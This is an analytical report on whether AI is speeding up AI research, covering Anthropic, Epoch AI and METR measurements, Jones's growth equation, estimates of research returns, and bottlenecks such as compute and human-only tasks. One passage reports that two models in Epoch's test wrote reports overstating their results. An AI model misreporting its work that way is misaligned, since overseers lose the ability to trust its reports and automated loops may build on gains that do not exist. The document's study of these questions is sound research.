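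A more ambitious project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, asked agents to work on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own score is the floor, and the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers is the ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the method recovers:

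(score achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week, and the AI agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the humans would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how nine agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum.

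The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents had a total of 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Most importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), repeated the success on a wider set of problems. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Someone had already described each fault well enough to measure it. Whether the methods would work on much larger models is a separate question, as it was for weak supervision.

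### Inventing methods

The agents in these two studies did invent methods, so AI can do some of this work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

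Both models wrote reports that overstated their results. This wastes time when people read the reports and rerun the experiments, but in a fully automated loop, the next round might build on a gain that did not exist.

Two newer models did better in Epoch's test but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. That knowledge makes their results hard to interpret, because remembering an idea is easier than inventing it. Any such test is useful only for a short time, because once people have written about a method, later models may learn it in training, and the testers need a new test.

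Epoch and Anthropic may have gotten different results largely because they compared AI agents with different kinds of human work. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, the agents had to beat what two people had done in one week. In Epoch's test, they had to match a method already known to work, which researchers had probably found only after many other ideas failed. An AI could beat a typical week of human research and still fall well short of the best recent discovery. Progress in AI depends on both ordinary research and discoveries like these, which are rarer.

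Open-ended questions are harder because agents must also decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a reliable success rate, but the study separates the ability to do the engineering from the ability to produce research that an expert would accept. Most benchmarks measure the two together.

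Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, and one accepted paper does not show how often the system produces good work.

### Choosing what to study

Researchers constantly decide what to try next. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos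 Preview won 64 per cent.

These figures do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently choose badly one time in ten. If the testers look only at moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well nine times out of ten, even though the two are equally good. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because every model was tested on the same moments. However, a Claude judge may favour the kind of step that newer Claude models suggest.

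Choosing the next step in a session is also easier than choosing a project. A bad step may waste an hour, and the next result often reveals the mistake, whereas a bad project can take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge projects by asking them to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

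Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that judgement has got worse, but there is no sign in these results that newer models' judgement of proposals has improved along with their much better coding and mathematics.

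The *TASTE* labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, not how the research turned out. Experts can be wrong, so a model could in principle score badly because it was right where they were wrong. The human figure of 77 per cent also suggests that experts often disagree. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models sometimes predicted which research ideas would work more accurately than human experts did. But predicting the outcome of a given experiment is a narrower task than deciding which problem deserves a year's effort, and nobody has a quick way to score that decision.

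The way people use AI fits this division between execution and judgement. Anthropic used a classifier to sort decisions in Claude Code sessions into planning, such as what to do and when the work is finished, and execution, such as which files to change. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produce. This is weaker evidence, because a one-sentence plan can require thousands of lines of code.

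Anthropic doubts that the gap in judgement will hold back progress much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does that work, people can spend their time choosing directions. Models may also acquire judgement later, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The *TASTE* rerun gives some reason to doubt that they are acquiring it yet.

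### The 26 per cent figure

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues trace the 26 per cent figure to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which M. Favaro and P. Wright wrote for Anthropic.

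Sources differ slightly on what the figure covers. Chan and colleagues describe it as work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish when given only a general instruction. Under that description, somebody may still have to do the rest of the task.

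Even on the stronger reading, the gain in speed depends on how much time people used to spend on the tasks that make up the 26 per cent. If those tasks used to fill 26 per cent of everyone's time and now take none, the work goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The gain is smaller if many of them are tasks that nobody would have bothered to do without AI. The figure is most useful for tracking change over time, provided Anthropic keeps classifying the work in the same way.

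OpenAI published a different measure in the same month. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. These figures measure how much AI was used, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better algorithm.

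### Why common measures overstate acceleration

**Lines of code.** In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, according to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Redwood guessed on its blog that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Some of the extra code is valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it without Claude, so Anthropic did not save four years of research time.

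In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. The median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People making this estimate have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which many have not done for months, and they may remember the time AI saved more readily than the time they spent correcting it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged it to be little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's own research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

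Even an accurate estimate of productivity would leave the pace of AI progress uncertain. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that people would need to work about 40 times faster, finds that implausible, and guesses that 5 times faster would be enough. The estimates differ mostly because nobody knows how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back when they work faster.

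Benchmarks favour the work AI does best because they need tasks that can be scored. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but these relied heavily on mathematics and programming. Passing a test may also require less than doing the job. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study which found that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench tests would not be accepted into the real projects.

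Faster progress on benchmarks can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Human researchers could have produced that change by finding a better way to train models. Faster growth in computing power could have a similar effect. Showing that AI is speeding up AI research requires ruling out these causes.

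### An outside estimate of the real pace

The best assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They judged from this evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

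The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

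The last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another possible reason is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. These explanations have opposite implications for whether 1.9 is too high.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share is applied to the main estimate, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI to check it.

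News reports left out some of these qualifications. In its opening summary, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. That limit matters because AI is weakest at problems that nobody has specified, and the index contains few of them.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The unpublished version of its report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's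 July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### What better measures would look like

METR has avoided the problem of self-estimates by running randomised trials in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones seem to speed them up. But the trials are becoming less reliable, as METR (2026) explained that month. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these are the people AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure how long developers worked when they ran several agents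 at once.

Companies could run better trials on their own staff. They could randomly assign whole projects to teams using either the newest model or one from six months earlier, give each team the same computing budget, and have experts judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Few researchers would refuse to work with a slightly older model. These trials would measure only the effect of the latest improvement, but this is more relevant than the total effect of AI to a loop in which each model helps build the next.

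The most informative tests of invention would follow Epoch's design, with enough methods to give a reliable average, all too recent for the models to know. Testers would also need to try each winning method on a much larger model. To test judgement, they could ask models and experts to rank proposals before the research begins, then see which projects succeed. This would take a year or more, but the rankings would be judged by results instead of experts' opinions.

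Measuring the overall pace of research requires company records. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving and what share of research contributions comes from AI. They also ask how companies divide their spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Without this spending breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether progress comes from better research or a bigger budget. For instance, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

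Little of this information is public. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an October report as a rare look inside companies pursuing self-improving AI. METR saw much more at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled but cannot check most of the reasoning behind it.

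## When improvement feeds on itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the company will have better AI researchers sooner, but it will also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger, and an equation from growth economics shows how to compare them.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, it reads:

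rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much A rises in, say, a month. L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.52 (2^0.6), because some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

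The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or the improvement as a fraction of the current level:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.4 and the team stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76, a drop of about a quarter. To keep growth steady, the laboratory has to hire enough people for L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. This ratio is r, the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, r is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

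### When AI supplies the labour

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate this number for OpenAI, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the chips could support around 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. If efficiency doubled, the same chips could run 40 million researchers.

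Labour is therefore proportional to computing power times efficiency, or C × A. Ord shows what happens when this replaces L in Jones's equation:

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. The exponent of A is then positive, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. This means that doubling the research effort has to more than double efficiency, because efficiency supplies the next round of effort.

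Ord uses r differently, for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, his r is 1.2, while the ratio λ/β is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how far a system is from that point.

The condition doesn't include δ or C, so more productive researchers or a larger stock of chips would speed up every round without making each round faster than the last. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. The doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with r above or below 1.

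### Shorter and longer doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87 per cent as long. If β is 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
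|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 6 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

Every column reaches ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. After the first two doublings, the columns with r at 1.5 and 0.75 are less than two months apart, so an observer with noisy data could easily confuse them.

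Taken literally, the column with r at 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Something would prevent this, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from years in which people did the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares how fast software improved in three fields with how fast research effort grew, measured by the number of papers published each year.

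| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies wholly above it.

Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. The calculation starts from a recent estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 1.5 years, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r stays the same, and that nothing else holds progress back.

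The 1.5-year figure is less certain than the claim that r exceeds 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of their work would be duplicated. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. Their data cannot reliably separate λ from β, but they hope the ratio is still about right. Even if it is, the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

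If the ratio stayed the same but λ were 0.6, β would be about 0.43 and the difference between them would be 0.17 instead of 0.39. Progress would then take about three years to become ten times as fast. Efficiency would have to improve nearly a millionfold by then, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation, and software may not have that much room for improvement.

Counting papers is also a rough way to measure research effort. Language models rely on residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), an idea that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out vision research. If the omitted work grew more slowly than the rest, the true r is higher. The rapid growth of computing power over the same years could cause an error in the other direction. Some improvements, including the transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs,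 so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have found much less.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing in place of papers. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Automation would then multiply only the remaining third, labour, which would cut their estimates of r by two-thirds and put them all below 1. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, the condition for acceleration is stricter still. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ideas would have to get easier to find.

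Jones's equation may not hold at these speeds. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year. It puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The estimates above use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore focuses mainly on how much computing power a model needs to run at a fixed level of performance. Pooling this with three estimates from training, Tadepalli finds that efficiency has doubled about every 9 months. The number of staff at leading laboratories has doubled about every 9.7 months,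 so r is 9.7/9 = 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The pooled estimates disagree widely. Prices for running openly available models suggest that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. Counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale gives growth of about 9 per cent a year and an r of 0.1.

Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate by Erdil and colleagues that puts r at 0.83 for computer chess. Chess ratings show how good the programs were each year, whereas the AI fields have only an average rate of improvement. So the field with the best record of output has an r below 1, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

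Jones's equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Acceleration then requires two changes to happen quickly enough. The computing power needed to run AI must fall, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread thinly over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink, or those tasks will hold up all the others.

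Tadepalli measures the shrinking share using METR's time horizons and the spread of lengths among METR's tasks. By this measure, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that AI could not yet do. The return from wider automation is then 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. This figure is probably too high, because Tadepalli treats a task's length as its difficulty. For example, a person can choose between two research proposals quickly, but models do it barely better than chance.

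When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both requirements held in 49 per cent of draws. This figure is not the probability of acceleration, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

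### The loop while people still do part of the work

Self-sustaining acceleration could begin before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to find out whether it has begun. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes discovery 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, and where several chains lead to the same result, their products add up. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes discovery more than 1 per cent faster across all chains combined.

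Efficiency affects discovery in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, which in Jones's equation gives an elasticity of 1−β. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which speeds up research. Suppose that β is 0.5, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability makes discovery 0.2 per cent faster. The total elasticity is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and progress slows. If better models raise the 0.2 to 0.3, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though people may still do much of the work.

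In the special case of full automation, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency supplies 1 per cent more labour, which makes discovery λ per cent faster. The total is 1−β+λ, the exponent in the AI version of Jones's equation.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

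They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For improvement to sustain itself, that gain has to raise research effort by 1 per cent, so a one-point gain has to raise it by about 1/0.065, or 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

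The actual effect seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet 3.7, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs.

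This is compatible with the calculation in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 1.5 years. Chan and colleagues start from a point where AI does all the research, so every gain in efficiency adds a proportional amount of labour, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the present, when people still do part of the work and a better model adds much less. The results remain compatible even if both use the same return to research, because the average r of 1.39 from the three fields lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to 11, which is still above 9. Chan and colleagues cite the calibration as evidence that AI has not yet reached the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably approaching it.

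The 9 per cent figure is rough, and several of its weaknesses make it too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain is also in staff labour only, and research needs experiments too. If labour counted for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would only double the effort, and 9 per cent a point would fall to about 4 per cent. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

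However, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the effect has risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no more certain. Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which an effect of 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort may now be growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six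 months, and counting this as research effort would lower the return. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out revenue. Better models earn money that pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund much of their spending. This wider loop could speed up progress even if algorithms alone could not. An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising code while its usefulness in the rest of the economy rises at the old pace.

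### The November evidence

The calibration dates from before METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that finding to estimate how much extra labour AI must be supplying. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if AI sped up only the algorithms, they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Months of faster progress have also used up easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that the labour multiplier is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

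A rise from fourfold to tenfold would meet the 15 per cent requirement if all of it counted as research effort and Anthropic's models had gained fewer than about six points in the meantime. If labour counts for only half, as Cotra assumes, the limit would be about three points.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the figure depends on METR's estimate being right. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, which came out about two weeks before the company planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The staff reports are not independent support either, because they share the weaknesses of earlier surveys.

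### Data that would narrow the estimates

Better figures for efficiency would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Companies could publish how much computing power their successive models need, in training and in use, to reach the same score. Public estimates of training compute have been unreliable since 2024.

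Spending figures would show how much AI labour contributes to research. If a company divides its research budget well, the share it spends on each input equals that input's elasticity, so if 10 per cent of the budget goes on running AI researchers, 1 per cent more AI labour adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share any company spends on AI labour.

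The effect of one more point of capability is harder to infer from accounts. Trials that compare teams using newer and older models would measure it directly if they also recorded both models' index scores.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how far computing power limits research by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They would also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips to run that test at full size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper first step: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

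## What could slow or stop the loop

In the calculation where progress becomes ten times as fast within 1.5 years, AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. Real laboratories need chips for experiments, people may still do some of the work, and large models take months to train. Any of these could keep the loop from accelerating even if r is above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

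Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A taxi firm with ten cars gains little by hiring its hundredth driver, because drivers and cars are complements. If AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, labour and computing power would be substitutes. If every idea needed a large test, they would be complements, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

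Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily companies can substitute computing for researchers. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a cost-conscious company will use about σ per cent more computing per researcher. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One estimate indicated that computing and researchers are substitutes, and the other that they are complements.

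When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. At this value, halving the relative price would make a company use about six times as much computing per researcher. Labour and computing would be strong substitutes, and r above 1 would be enough for acceleration.

When they counted near-frontier experiments, trial runs about as large as a company's main training runs, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main training runs had grown faster than the price of computing had fallen, so each full-size experiment cost more. For example, if computing costs half as much but a full-size run needs ten times as much of it, the experiment costs five times as much. The companies still paid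 for these experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something. On this estimate, a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop speeding up progress.

The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain fraction of the largest training run. That can't be settled with Whitfill and Wu's data. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

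Using small experiments to predict large ones, the usual reply, could temporarily ease the shortage. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, a company can do a thousand experiments with the resources for one full-size run. But a fixed advantage like this raises the number of experiments only once, and then the shortage returns. To escape it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from ever smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly achieve this. They also note that better algorithms alone don't remove the shortage, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

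Some improvements may not show up in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

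### Tasks that stay human

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of which are spent on work only people can do. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes ten days, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If h is the human share of the original time and AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

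| Share of work that stays human | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A laboratory capped at a tenfold speedup could still do two years' work in under three months, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. But the pace would then stop rising because of the work left to people. If human work made up 10 per cent of a project and everything else ran a hundred times as fast, the human work would take up 92 per cent of the project's time.

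The human share may shrink. If each new model takes over half of the remaining human work, the cap rises from 10 to 20 to 40. Tadepalli's model of research has the human-only share fall as AI improves. Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks still require humans. Nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Choosing research projects is the obvious candidate at present, since models judge proposals little better than chance.

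New human tasks may also appear. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress could then be very fast while people stayed central to it. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, as engineers whose agents write the code now have much more code to check.

### Long training runs

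The largest training runs can take three months or more. If a new model needs three months of research followed by three months of training, making the research a hundred times as fast cuts the cycle from six months to just over three, not quite doubling the pace.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model with further training, which takes hours to weeks. They can also use a more efficient training method. One that needs a tenth of the computing can reach the same level of ability in nine days instead of 90. But a developer who uses the whole gain to shorten the run has none left for making the model more capable. Extra chips can speed up a run only so far, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one.

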